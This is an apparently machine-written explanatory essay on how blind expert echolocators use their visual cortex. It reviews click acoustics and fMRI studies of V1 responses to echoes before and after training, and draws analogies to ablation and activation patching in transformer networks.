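# Visual cortex in blind echolocators and the reuse of components in trained neural networks

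## Echolocation, visual cortex and the parts of a network

Human echolocation is the ability to perceive surrounding objects by making sounds and listening to their echoes. Like bats and dolphins, some blind people echolocate. They click their tongues as they walk and use the echoes to locate obstacles such as walls and parked cars. The most practised also hike and ride bicycles this way. The skill was once called "facial vision" because many scientists believed that blind people felt changes in air pressure on their skin. *Echolocation in Humans* (Thaler and Goodale, 2016) recounts how experiments at Cornell University in the 1940s and 50s showed that they were using their hearing.

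Neuroscientists took an interest in the subject because echoes also raise activity in the primary visual cortex of blind experts, the area that receives signals from the eyes in sighted people. This may show, as many readers believe, that old circuitry in neural systems can readily be reused for new work, but that depends on what the area was receiving before the person went blind and on what it does with the echoes now. The question matters to people who study the insides of AI systems because they too label a part of a network by the work they have seen it do. If further training or a change of task gives that part different work, the label will no longer be accurate, and any safety check that relies on it may fail.

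### How a click carries distance and direction

Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, and an echo covers the distance to the surface twice. The delay is therefore t = 2d/c, where d is the distance and c the speed of sound. An echo from a surface 40 cm away returns after 0.8/343 seconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds (ms), and one from 1.5 m away returns after about 8.7 ms. The ears are a little behind the mouth, which lengthens the path slightly. García-Lázaro and Teng (2026) allowed 12 cm for this, or about a third of a millisecond, when they synthesised echoes for their listeners in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*.

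*Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation in Early and Late Blind* (Thaler, Arnott and Goodale, 2011) puts the length of a click at about 10 ms, which is long compared with these delays, so the click would still be sounding when the echo came back from either surface. *Mouth-clicks used by blind expert human echolocators* (Thaler, Reich and colleagues, 2017) reports a finer measurement of about 3 ms, based on more than 9,500 clicks from three experts. A click that short would cover less of the echo.

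| Distance to surface | Delay of echo | Overlap with a 10 ms click | Overlap with a 3 ms click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 2.3 ms | 7.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 50 cm | 2.9 ms | 7.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 1 m | 5.8 ms | 4.2 ms | none |
| 1.5 m | 8.7 ms | 1.3 ms | none |

Even when a sound and its echo do not overlap, the listener may not hear them as separate events. People listening passively generally need more than 5 ms between the two to notice the echo as distinct. Yet *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (Thaler, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the eight experienced echolocators tested with wooden disks could detect a shift of about 3 cm at a distance of 50 cm, and of 7 cm at 150 cm. Those shifts change the echo's delay by only 0.17 ms and 0.41 ms.

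It is still unclear how they do it. One possible cue is loudness, since a farther surface returns a weaker echo, but loudness alone should let people detect changes of about 20 per cent at best, and the experts managed about 5 per cent. Another is the colouring of the sound. When a sound mixes with a delayed copy of itself, the two reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at those in between. The reinforced frequencies are 1/t apart, where t is the delay, which comes to 429 Hz for a surface at 40 cm and 418 Hz for one at 41 cm. A listener can hear this spacing as a faint pitch. The experiment did not separate these cues. Blind experts may also resolve shorter delays than the sighted listeners on whom the 5 ms figure is mostly based.

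Echolocators judge direction by comparing the sound at their two ears. An echo from a surface on the right reaches the right ear slightly earlier and louder than the left. The difference in arrival time is never more than about half a millisecond, and according to the *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* it helps with pure tones only up to 1.5 or 2 kHz. Above that, the difference in loudness is the better guide because the head blocks some of the sound from reaching the far ear. Experts' clicks are strongest between 2 and 4 kHz and have some energy near 10 kHz, so loudness is probably the main cue.

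There is some evidence that it does. In *Human Echolocators Have Better Localization Off Axis*, Thaler, Norman and colleagues (2022) asked nine expert echolocators to judge which way a disk one metre away had moved. The smallest shift they could detect averaged 4.2° when the disk was straight ahead, 3.4° when it was 45° to the side and 7.6° at 90°. The advantage at 45° is unexpected, because people locate ordinary sound sources best straight ahead. It may arise because the loudness difference between the ears changes fastest around 45°, as published acoustic measurements of human heads show. But nobody in the experiment altered this loudness cue to test whether performance changed too.

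García-Lázaro and Teng played trains of 2 to 11 identical clicks with their echoes. Blind expert echolocators could locate the virtual object at smaller angles when the trains had more clicks.

### Visual cortex and what a scanner measures

The primary visual cortex, or V1, lies in and around the calcarine sulcus, a deep fold at the back of the brain. Each hemisphere's V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, and neighbouring patches of cortex handle neighbouring points of the scene. Neuroscientists call this layout the retinotopic map. Inouye, and independently Holmes and Lister, discovered it by comparing the blind patches in wounded soldiers' vision with the paths of the bullets through their skulls. *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons do not Scale with Changes in Cortical Magnification Factor*, a paper on macaque V1, describes this history in its introduction.

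The map gives more cortex to each degree of the visual field near the centre of gaze than further out. In *Unpacking the V1 map*, Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people and fitted the amount of cortex per degree with the formula M = A/(r + B), where r is the angle from the centre of gaze. With their values of A = 17.9 and B = 1.2, a degree gets about 5.6 mm of cortex at 2° from the centre and under 1.8 mm at 9°.

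The ear has no such map of space. The inner ear sorts sound by frequency, and the brain works out direction by comparing the signals from the two ears. If an echo from the left activates the patch of V1 that would respond to a light on the left, another part of the brain has presumably already worked out the echo's direction.

Nearly all the evidence about V1 in echolocators comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which registers changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, but the vessels supply more fresh blood than the extra use requires. This reduces the amount of oxygen-depleted haemoglobin in the area, and because depleted haemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal, the signal rises. These changes in signal are small. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) had volunteers do mental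 arithmetic. In regions where the signal rose, it rose by 0.37 per cent, while blood flow rose by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent.

The same study raised a doubt about the method. In about 40 per cent of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) whose signal changed reliably, oxygen use appeared to change in the opposite direction. That figure is probably too high, because Epp and colleagues sorted the voxels by the group's typical change in oxygen use without testing whether that change differed reliably from zero, and noisy estimates often fall on the wrong side of zero by chance. A fall in signal is much harder to interpret than a rise, but the echolocation scans show rises, and over whole regions a rise in signal did go with a rise in oxygen use.

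Timing is a more basic limit. The review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that the blood response comes a few seconds after the neural activity and lasts about three seconds. A click and its echo from a nearby wall are over within about 20 ms, so the scanner cannot separate them by timing. Researchers instead use a contrast, the difference in measured activity between two conditions. For every voxel, they subtract the average signal during condition B from the average during condition A, then divide by the standard error of that difference. Voxels that pass a chosen threshold appear in colour on the published map.

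What the map shows depends on the choice of B. If B is silence, the map shows whatever responds to any sound. If B is the same recording of clicks and street noise with the echoes removed, as in the comparison that Thaler, Arnott and Goodale used with their two blind experts, the map should show the response to the echoes. A blank region on such a map may have been very active in both conditions. It may also have responded slightly more to one of them, but not enough to pass the threshold.

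### The parts of a trained network

A transformer, the kind of network that current language models use, splits text into pieces and gives each piece a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from some positions in the text to others, and neurons transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. "Component" can mean any part that a researcher chooses to study: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many activations. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour.

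Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh from each input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data or a new task, changes the weights. A new prompt changes only the activations, so a component can behave differently on two prompts even though its weights are the same.

Researchers test what a component contributes in two basic ways, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component and see what the network can no longer do. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this in four language models by replacing a component's activity with its average over a set of reference prompts and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. In activation patching, researchers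 replace the component's activity with its activity from another run. Mohapatra and Bassett, for instance, took a head's output from a run in which one stated fact was different and followed the effect on a later head. Ablation shows whether the model needs the component, while patching can also show which information passes through it.

A brain scan is most like reading a neural network's activations. It shows that an area responds, but not whether any other part of the brain uses the response.

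### Three accounts of recruitment

Suppose that V1 starts to respond to echoes in somebody who has lost their sight. A small model separates the things that might have happened:

y = f(g_v·v + g_a·a)

Here y is the area's response, v is the visual input and a is the auditory input. The gains g_v and g_a weight the two inputs, and f is the operation the area performs on their weighted sum. For a totally blind person, v is zero, so y = f(g_a·a).

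On the first account, amplified existing input, g_a starts small but above zero, and blindness or practice raises it while f stays the same. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. Inhibition that normally suppresses the auditory signal may weaken, or neurons deprived of visual input may amplify their other inputs to keep their activity stable.

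In the second account, the area applies the same computation to a new input, and g_a rises from exactly zero. This requires a new route into the area to open. In sighted people, V1 finds edges by comparing light at neighbouring places. If V1 in blind echolocators found the edge of a wall by comparing the strength of echoes from neighbouring directions, f would be the same.

A new computation means that f itself changes. For example, V1 would be performing a new computation if it stopped comparing neighbouring places and started tracking the grammar of a sentence.

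The model is crude, since a real area contains millions of neurons and gets much of its input as feedback from later areas. It is also ambiguous when f only multiplies its input. If f(x) = kx, the response to sound is k·g_a·a, and no recording of y can distinguish a doubled k from a doubled g_a. A new computation therefore has to mean a change in what the area picks out of its input, not just a stronger response.

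Thresholds cause a similar difficulty. Let f(x) be zero up to 0.10 and x − 0.10 beyond it. An auditory input of 0.05 produces no response, although it arrives every time. If the threshold drops to 0.02, the same input yields 0.03. Strictly speaking, f has changed, but the area has gained no new ability, so it seems more sensible to count this as amplification.

The amplification and new-input accounts differ only in the starting value of g_a, so telling them apart requires measuring that value. Researchers usually use sighted people as a stand-in for a blind person's earlier state, and their scans often show no detectable effect in V1 for the contrast of interest. An example with invented numbers shows why this is weak evidence about the starting value.

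Suppose f(x) = x, so that y is the signal change in per cent, and a is 1 when the recording contains echoes and 0 when it does not. A sighted listener with a gain of g_a = 0.02 then has a true contrast of 0.02 per cent. Suppose also that the standard error after a scanning session is 0.05 per cent, and that the researchers colour a voxel only if its contrast exceeds three standard errors, or 0.15 per cent. The sighted listener's voxel will be coloured in about one session in 200. A blind expert with a gain of 0.40 has a true contrast of 0.40 per cent, close to the rise that Epp and colleagues measured during arithmetic. This is eight standard errors, so the expert's voxel will be coloured almost every time.

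The published figure would show a blank V1 beside a bright one, just as it would if the sighted listener's gain were exactly zero. To detect the contrast of 0.02 at the same threshold, the researchers would need a standard error 7.5 times smaller. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, they would need about 56 times as much scanning.

A blank region still gives an upper limit on the gain. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.12. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain almost a third as large as the expert's. Readers cannot work out this limit if a study reports only which voxels passed the threshold.

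More scanning would not solve every problem with comparing sighted and blind people, because the groups differ in many ways besides echolocation. Finding no gain in one group is also weak evidence about the other group's past. Scanning the same people before and after they learn to echolocate avoids these problems. Neither design shows that the V1 response is useful to the person. Showing that requires an intervention, the equivalent of ablation in a network.

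Makin and Krakauer, who argue that true reorganisation does not occur, build these requirements into what they mean by the word. An area has reorganised only if it meets three conditions:

- It receives a novel input (or, in motor cortex, sends a novel output).
- It performs a novel computation, one that the same area does not perform in a typical member of the species.
- The novel input and computation are relevant to behaviour.

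In the model, g_a has to start at zero and f has to change. The third condition is not part of the equation because it concerns whether later areas use y. If they don't, V1 can respond to every echo without helping a person find a door.

The standard is high, and a brain area can be useful without meeting it. Even if damage to V1 left a blind person unable to hear where a wall stands, the case would not meet the standard if V1 had always received a little auditory input and was processing it much as it processes light.

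## Brain scans of blind expert echolocators

Before 2011 nobody had scanned the brains of people who echolocate with their own clicks. The closest study had found raised activity in and around V1 when blind people located objects using an ultrasonic device that turned echoes into audible tones. But natural echoes are much fainter than those tones, and a person who clicks has to pick out the echo from the click they have just made. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale wanted to know whether natural echoes would also raise activity in this area.

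### Two experts and two sighted controls

The four people scanned included two blind men who echolocated with clicks every day. EB, aged 43, had some sight until he was 13 months old, when he lost his eyes to retinoblastoma, a cancer of the retina. LB, aged 27, lost his sight at 14 because his optic nerves had wasted away. The other two, C1 and C2, were sighted men of matching ages who did not echolocate.

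People cannot click normally in a scanner because they have to keep their heads and mouths still and protect their ears from the noise. So before the scan, the researchers recorded each expert's clicks and echoes with microphones in his ears, then played the recordings back through earphones in the scanner. In each trial, the recording played during 12 seconds without scanner noise, and then the scanner ran for 2 seconds to catch the delayed blood response.

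To check that the recordings preserved the useful part of the echoes, the researchers placed a pole 1.5 m away and measured how far from straight ahead it had to be before the men could tell which side it was on. EB needed about 3°, whether he clicked or listened to a recording. LB needed about 9° when he clicked and about 22° when he listened, so he could use much less of his usual skill in the scanner.

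The main experiment used recordings from a courtyard, where each expert had stood clicking in front of a tree, a car or a lamp post. For every recording, the researchers made a control version without echoes. They recorded the same spot while the man stood silent, copied the first 10 to 20 ms of each click from the original recording, and added these clicks to the new recording at the same times. The listener had to say whether he heard a tree, a car, a pole or no object. Each man heard 48 trials with echoes and 48 without.

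Compared with silence, the courtyard recordings strongly raised activity in the auditory cortex of all four men. In EB and LB, recordings with echoes produced more activity in calcarine cortex, where V1 lies, than recordings without echoes, but there was no detectable difference in auditory cortex. The increase was larger in EB, mostly in his right hemisphere. In C1 and C2, the researchers found no difference between the two kinds of recording anywhere in the brain, even when they relaxed the threshold from p < 0.001 to p < 0.01.

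They applied these thresholds to each voxel without correcting for the many thousands of voxels in a brain, so some voxels would have passed by chance. But chance is unlikely to have produced clusters in the calcarine cortex of both experts and neither control.

A more interesting worry is that the control recordings lacked more than the echo. The researchers made them by copying each click from the left-ear recording into both ears, which also removed the natural differences between the ears. Part of the calcarine response could therefore be to clicks that sounded as if they came from a real place. The control recordings may also have kept some echo. The objects were about 1 m away, so their echoes began about 5.8 ms after the click, within the 10 to 20 ms that the researchers copied, although they chose each piece by hand to avoid this. Leftover echo would have made the contrast smaller,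 so it cannot explain the result.

Auditory cortex may still respond to echoes even though the scans showed no effect there, since a faint echo may have added too little to an already strong response for the scanner to detect. Arnott, Thaler and colleagues (2013) make this point about their own very similar design in *Shape-specific activation of occipital cortex in an early blind echolocation expert*. The signal in auditory cortex needs 9 to 12 seconds of quiet to settle after a noise, and the next recording began only about two seconds after the scanner stopped. They also found that EB's auditory cortex responded more to recordings with clearer echoes, although these were quieter overall.

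Thaler and colleagues also tried to work out what calcarine cortex was doing. They reasoned that if it compared each click with its echo, it should be equally active when the echo was missing, which it was not. They thought it more plausible that calcarine cortex performed some spatial computation on input from auditory areas. Their argument against comparison is loose, because a comparison could easily take more activity when there are two sounds to compare.

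The researchers used recordings of objects 40 cm away and 20° to the left or right to test whether V1 in each hemisphere responds more to echoes from the opposite side, as it does to light. EB's calcarine cortex did respond more to echoes from the opposite side, and his auditory cortex showed no such preference. LB showed no preference in either area. But when LB repeated the task outside the scanner, he named the correct side on 16 of 32 trials, which is chance level, while EB was right every time. If LB could not hear which side an echo came from, his brain would be unlikely to show a preference, so his result is weak evidence about how his V1 is organised. The researchers could not rule out that EB's preference came from his attention moving to the side of the echo.

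### What the sighted controls can show

C1 and C2 could see, had no experience of echolocation beyond some training with the experts' recordings, and did not perceive what the experts perceived. They could tell the courtyard recordings with echoes from those without, but described them only as "somehow different" and could not identify the objects. In another task they correctly sorted recordings of moving and stationary surfaces, but said they had used the rhythm of the clicks and had not heard anything move. The calcarine response in EB and LB might therefore come from blindness, from years of practice, or from perceiving an object in space by any means, and comparing them with C1 and C2 cannot separate these explanations.

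Thaler and colleagues avoided the obvious controls, blind people who did not echolocate, because blind people are more sensitive to echoes than sighted people even when they do not consciously use them. *Visual sensory stimulation interferes with people’s ability to echolocate object size*, a later paper on echolocation in sighted people, also cites this finding. Blind controls might therefore echolocate a little without knowing it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

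That is a problem, but using sighted controls creates a worse one. Earlier studies had already shown that visual cortex often responds to sound in blind people, as the paper notes. Without blind controls, researchers could mistake an effect of blindness for an effect of echolocation.

They answer that the echo contrast controls for blindness. If EB's V1 simply responded to any sound, it would respond equally to both recordings and the subtraction would cancel the response. This excludes an indiscriminate response to sound, but not a V1 that responds more when a sound carries more spatial information or attracts more attention. Any blind person might have such a V1 without ever having practised echolocation. To test this, researchers would have to play the same pairs of recordings to blind people who do not echolocate, and later studies did.

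### A map of sound positions

Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, tested whether neighbouring echo positions activate neighbouring patches of V1, as neighbouring positions of light do. This extended the idea behind EB's left–right preference. They scanned five blind men who had echolocated daily for at least 20 years, five blind men who did not echolocate and five sighted men.

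The echoes came from a wooden disc 1 m away, placed 5°, 10°, 20° or 40° to the left or right. A loudspeaker at the participant's mouth produced an artificial click, and microphones in his ears recorded the click and its echo. For comparison, the researchers also recorded the loudspeaker at the same eight positions, with no disc, and called these recordings source sounds. The sighted men also saw small lights at those positions.

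For each voxel in V1, the researchers found the position whose timing best matched the voxel's activity. They used an atlas to predict, from the folds of each person's cortex, which part of the visual field the voxel would normally handle. They then measured the map by correlating the observed and predicted positions across all the voxels in V1. A random arrangement gives a correlation of zero, and the sighted men's responses to the lights gave a practical upper limit.

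Three of the five experts, EE1, EE3 and EE5, had significantly higher correlations for echoes than the controls. The other two had no obvious pattern. The experts who had maps in V1 also had similar maps in the neighbouring visual areas, V2 and V3, which makes it less likely that the maps were noise.

However, V1 could produce a high correlation without a complete map, even if it had no information about how far to the side an echo was. If equal numbers of voxels belong to each of the eight positions and every voxel distinguishes only left from right, the correlation with the true positions is the average distance from the centre divided by the root-mean-square distance, or 18.75/23.05, which is 0.81. Norman and Thaler checked for this and found that EE1's result came from left and right alone. Only EE3 and EE5 showed both the side and the distance from the centre, so the evidence for a complete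 map comes from two people.

Among the five experts, the correlation between the quality of a person's map and their skill at locating echoes was 0.963. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.54 to nearly 1, so there probably is a relationship, but its strength is very uncertain. The ten controls showed no such relationship.

It is also unclear whether the correlation between echolocation skill and the clarity of the map in V1 means that V1 helps people echolocate. A person who cannot tell where an echo comes from cannot have a map of echo positions anywhere in the brain. If auditory areas worked out the positions and merely passed them on to V1, the best echolocators would still have the clearest maps there.

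### Could the experts have been picturing the positions?

Norman and Thaler reject the possibility that the maps came from experts picturing where each echo was, although imagery can activate V1. All 15 men could locate the source sounds very well, so if hearing and picturing a position were enough to produce a map, all of them should have had one for those sounds. None of the controls did. The blind controls should have had one even if imagery produced maps only in blind people.

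This is a good argument against the explanation that imagery automatically accompanies hearing in everyone, but a weaker one against explanations based on imagery or attention that practice has changed. The experts had spent decades building a picture of their surroundings from sound, and they may attend to where sounds come from in a way other people do not.

The experts' maps for source sounds were weaker than their maps for echoes, and only EE5's was significantly better than the controls'. If trained imagery were responsible, the source sounds should have produced maps at least as clear as the echoes did, since the experts located them easily. This is evidence against imagery, but it is weak because there were only five experts. The correlation with skill for source sounds was 0.799, with an interval from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the underlying relationship could be the same for both kinds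 of sound.

Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation for the maps because the sounds came in a fixed order. The positions always ran from left to right, so that people who could not locate echoes would still know which key to press. Everybody therefore knew where the next sound would be, and used the left hand for positions on the left. Expectation and finger movements alone cannot explain the maps, because the controls had the same expectations and made the same movements. But an expert who heard the disc at each position may have shifted his attention along with it, which a control who heard only clicks could not do. A random order would have reduced the effect of expectation, but not of attention drawn by the echo itself.

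### Blind controls give two different answers

Norman and Thaler (2023), in *The Occipital Place Area Is Recruited for Echo-Acoustically Guided Navigation*, scanned a larger group of 6 experts, 12 blind controls and 14 sighted controls. In some recordings, the participants heard what a person would hear while clicking their way along a coherent route through a simple maze. Other recordings contained the same clicks and echoes in a shuffled order that made no route, and others had clicks without echoes.

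All three groups detected the echoes almost perfectly, but the experts identified the route correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent for both control groups.

V1 responded more strongly to echoes, relative to no echoes, in the experts than in either control group, and the blind and sighted controls did not differ significantly. All six experts showed a stronger response with echoes than without, by 0.16 to 0.73 per cent signal change. These results are the best evidence that the response depends on experience with echolocation and that blindness alone does not produce it.

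V1 did not respond differently to coherent and shuffled routes. The experts' average difference was 0.08 per cent, and their individual values give a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.28, so the study could have missed a modest preference. The occipital place area did distinguish the two kinds of route. In sighted people, this area responds to the boundaries of a scene and helps them find their way through it. V1 seems to respond to something in the individual echoes of these recordings, whether or not the echoes make up a path.

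A weakness of the comparison with blind controls is that only one of the twelve was totally blind, compared with five of the six experts. The other controls could at least detect bright light, and a few had a small area of usable vision. The researchers reply that the blind and sighted controls resembled each other and differed greatly from the experts. But that result would be expected if V1 starts processing echoes only after it loses all visual input, since nearly everyone in both control groups still had some.

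The expert who could still detect bright light had a V1 contrast of 0.48 per cent, slightly above the experts' average of 0.45. This is evidence against this alternative, but a result from one person is not conclusive.

An earlier and much smaller study suggests the opposite. Fiehler, Schütz and colleagues (2015), in *Neural correlates of human echolocation of path direction during walking*, recorded three experts as they walked along a short corridor, making clicks. The corridor turned left, turned right or went straight on. They played the recordings, and versions without echoes, to the same three experts and to three blind and three sighted novices, who had first trained for about an hour. All nine could tell whether echoes were present, but most did poorly at judging the corridor's direction, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

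The right V1 was more active for echoes in two of the three experts, and also in two of the three blind novices:

| Participant | Experience | Remaining sight | Correct direction | Right V1 active for echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BE1 | Since age 8–10 | None | Not recorded | Yes |
| BE2 | Since age 4 | None | 41.1% | No |
| BE3 | Since age 3½ | None | 40.0% | Yes |
| BN1 | About an hour | Diffuse brightness | 32.1% | Yes |
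| BN2 | About an hour | Diffuse brightness | 35.7% | Yes |
| BN3 | About an hour | None | 50.0% | No |

Among these six people, the response required neither long practice nor total blindness, since BN1 and BN2 had it after an hour and could both detect brightness. It also did not go with success at the task. BN1 and BN2 were guessing, while BN3, who did not have the response, did best.

Fiehler and colleagues used an older, less sensitive scanner. Their recordings without echoes were also slightly quieter than those with echoes, so their result may partly reflect loudness. The 2023 recordings had the same fault, with a difference of about 3 decibels, but the 2023 result deserves more weight because the study had 12 blind controls rather than 3. The two findings are still compatible. A group average near zero can include a few individuals with a clear response, and an hour's training with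 feedback may have more effect than the two examples of each sound that Norman and Thaler's participants heard before they began. The safest conclusion is that practised echolocators are more likely to show the V1 response than other blind people, some of whom also show it.

### Shape and surface material

Researchers who compare recordings with and without echoes can never be sure that the echo is the only difference. Arnott and colleagues avoided this problem by playing the same recordings and changing the question. EB heard his own clicks reflected from a flat disc or a bowl, covered in either aluminium foil or cotton towelling. On some trials he judged the shape, on others the material, and on others whether the recording came from a soundproofed chamber or a hallway alcove.

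The shape question produced more activity than the material question in several of EB's occipital areas, including the rear tip of V1 and regions that respond to the shapes of objects in sighted people. The sounds were identical for both questions, so acoustics cannot explain the difference. Difficulty might explain it, because EB got 92 per cent of the material questions right but only 58 per cent of the shape questions, which was not significantly better than guessing. The authors point out that in many of these areas the response to clicks without echoes, which required no judgement, fell between the responses to the two questions. If the activity simply reflected effort, clicks without echoes should have produced the least.

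The location of the shape response may also have followed V1's retinotopic map. With the object straight ahead, the response was at the rear tip of V1, which handles the centre of the visual field. In a second experiment, with objects 20° to the side, it was further forward, where V1 handles the periphery. However, this evidence comes from one man, and the two experiments used different objects.

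Two other blind experts did not show EB's pattern. CB, who was blind from birth, took up echolocation at about 40, and LB started about three years after losing his sight. Arnott and colleagues suggest that a little early vision followed by echolocation from early childhood may have shaped EB's visual cortex in a special way. The 2023 scans do not support this as a general rule. Among the experts scanned, the strongest V1 response to echoes was in a woman blind from birth who had started at 31, and the weakest was in a man who had echolocated since early childhood.

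The area that expert echolocators use to judge surface material seems to lie outside V1. For her doctoral thesis, *Seeing with sound*, Milne (2014) scanned three experts, three blind controls and three sighted controls as they listened to echoes from different materials. She concluded that the experts may use a part of the parahippocampal cortex, on the underside of the brain, that processes materials. Arnott and colleagues note that earlier work had found that a nearby region responds to material when people hear it in ordinary sounds. This weakens the evidence for reuse, because an area already involved in judging materials by ear could judge them by echo without changing its function.

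### Differences that existed before the scan

In 2023, Norman and Thaler cited eight studies as evidence that expert echolocators use visual areas of the brain to process echoes, including work by Wallmeier and colleagues (2015) and Flanagin and colleagues (2017). The eight studies are not fully independent, because Thaler was an author of six of them and expert echolocators are so rare that the same people seem to take part repeatedly. EB took part in the 2011 and 2013 studies. The first expert in the 2023 study may also be EB, since he too lost his eyes to retinoblastoma at 13 months and had echolocated since early childhood, and his age fits. Another of the 2023 experts closely matches BE1 from the corridor study.

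If the first 2023 expert is EB, the man with the most extensive V1 response in 2011 had the weakest one in 2023. The 2023 recordings came from a mannequin's ears and may have suited him less well than recordings from his own ears. The size of the response seems to depend a good deal on the recordings and the task, so a ranking of experts from one study may not hold in another.

The evidence within a single person is fairly strong. EB's V1 is more active when he hears recordings with echoes than when he hears recordings without them, and researchers don't need a control group to establish that. They need controls to explain why his V1 responds this way, but that evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the participants to their groups.

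Practice may have strengthened the auditory input to V1 in expert echolocators, but the scans could equally well be explained by the experts having had more of this input from the outset. The experts found echolocation useful and kept it up for decades, while many other blind people never started, or tried it and stopped. If blind people with more auditory input to V1 find echoes easier to interpret, they would be more likely to persist, and the best of them would have the strongest responses. Scans would then show active V1 in experts, little activity in other blind people and a high correlation between V1 activity and skill, even if practice had changed nobody's brain.

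Scanning more experts would narrow the confidence intervals but would not separate the effects of blindness from those of practice. The clearest comparison would be with sighted people who have relied on echoes every day for 20 years. Closer matching would reduce some other differences between the groups, such as remaining sight, but it could not supply such people. Sighted people can learn to echolocate, however, and researchers have since scanned blind and sighted beginners before and after ten weeks of training.

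## What changes when people learn to echolocate

In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) taught 12 blind and 14 sighted adults to echolocate and scanned their brains before and after the training. Differences that already existed between experts and other people cannot explain a change between one person's two scans.

The trainees appear to be the controls from Norman and Thaler's 2023 maze study. The two papers report the same ages, eye conditions, recordings and task. If they are the same people, the blind and sighted controls whose V1 showed no average response to echoes in that study later took lessons, and the scans that followed show what changed.

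### Ten weeks of lessons

Each trainee attended 20 sessions of two to three hours. In every session they used clicks to judge which of two disks was larger and which way a rectangular board was tilted. They also used a keyboard to move through a virtual maze, hearing the clicks and echoes for each position, and explored real indoor and outdoor places with an experimenter.

| Task | Chance level | Blind trainees | Sighted trainees |
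|---|---|---|---|
| Larger disk, correct | 50% | 53.3% → 74.0% | 55.5% → 83.6% |
| Tilt of the board, correct | 25% | 36.1% → 62.3% | 40.2% → 75.6% |
| Time to finish a maze | – | 137 s → 57 s | 104 s → 41 s |

*Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021) found that some trainees became about as good as expert echolocators. Sighted people did better than blind people on some measures, but the researchers think age explains this better than sight does, since the median age was 26 in the sighted group and 45 in the blind group. Scientific American's *Anyone Can Learn Echolocation in Just 10 Weeks* reports that 83 per cent of the blind trainees described more independence and well-being three months later. The skill seems fairly specific to echoes. *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* (Thaler and Norman, 2021) found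 that blind people who had trained for ten weeks were no better at locating ordinary sounds.

The task in the scanner used coherent routes, shuffled routes and clicks without echoes, and was separate from the lessons. Trainees took the same test outside the scanner before each scan, and their accuracy at naming the route rose from 47 to 67 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the experts. Before the lessons, trainees could already tell which recordings contained echoes 97.5 per cent of the time, so a change in their brains' response to echoes is unlikely to mean only that they had begun to notice the echoes.

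### V1 before and after

Norman and colleagues examined V1, the primary auditory cortex (A1) and the occipital place area, treating the left and right hemispheres separately. For each they calculated three contrasts: sound minus silence, echoes minus no echoes, and coherent minus shuffled routes. Training had a significant effect on three of the results, shown here as per cent signal change for both groups together:

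| Area and contrast | Before | After | p | People whose response rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left V1, echoes minus no echoes | −0.009 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 15 of 26 |
| Right V1, echoes minus no echoes | −0.007 | 0.072 | 0.0498 | 16 of 26 |
| Right A1, sound minus silence | 0.187 | 0.254 | 0.033 | 16 of 26 |

The blind and sighted groups did not differ significantly in any of these increases. The recordings with echoes were slightly louder than those without, but this cannot explain the change because both scans used the same recordings. Even after training, the trainees' V1 contrast averaged only about 0.08 per cent, less than a fifth of the experts' 0.45 per cent on the same task.

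A contrast can increase because the response to echoes rises or the response to clicks without echoes falls. To find out which had happened, the researchers compared each kind of recording with silence. After training, left V1 was significantly more active during recordings with echoes than during silence (p = 0.015). The difference was not significant in right V1 (p = 0.068), so only left V1 gives good evidence of a greater response to echoes than to silence.

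The lessons produced no detectable change in how brain activity differed between coherent and shuffled routes, even though the trainees had become better at telling them apart. The occipital place area responded differently to the two in experts, but not in the trainees. Norman and colleagues suggest that this difference may take longer than ten weeks to develop.

### How secure the rise is

The study ran 18 tests for an effect of training (three areas in each of two hemispheres, on three contrasts), and the main text of the paper describes no correction for this number. With a threshold of 0.05, 18 tests produce 0.9 false positives on average, and if the tests were independent, three or more would pass by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Three passed, none by much. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by 18, to 0.0028, and none of the three results comes near that. In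 2023 Norman and Thaler multiplied their p-values by the number of areas they tested. The same rule here would raise the p-value for left V1 from 0.036 to about 0.11.

There are reasons to trust the V1 result more than these figures suggest. Studies of experts had already pointed to V1 and to this contrast, and both hemispheres changed by a similar amount. A separate whole-brain search, which did correct for the number of places searched, found a cluster of increased response to echoes that began in the right parietal lobe and reached V1. However, the researchers had blurred these images with a 12 mm filter, which can spread activity into neighbouring areas. A significant cluster also shows only that activity rose somewhere inside it. The paper is also inconsistent about where the cluster met V1, placing it at the rear in the results section and at the front in the discussion.

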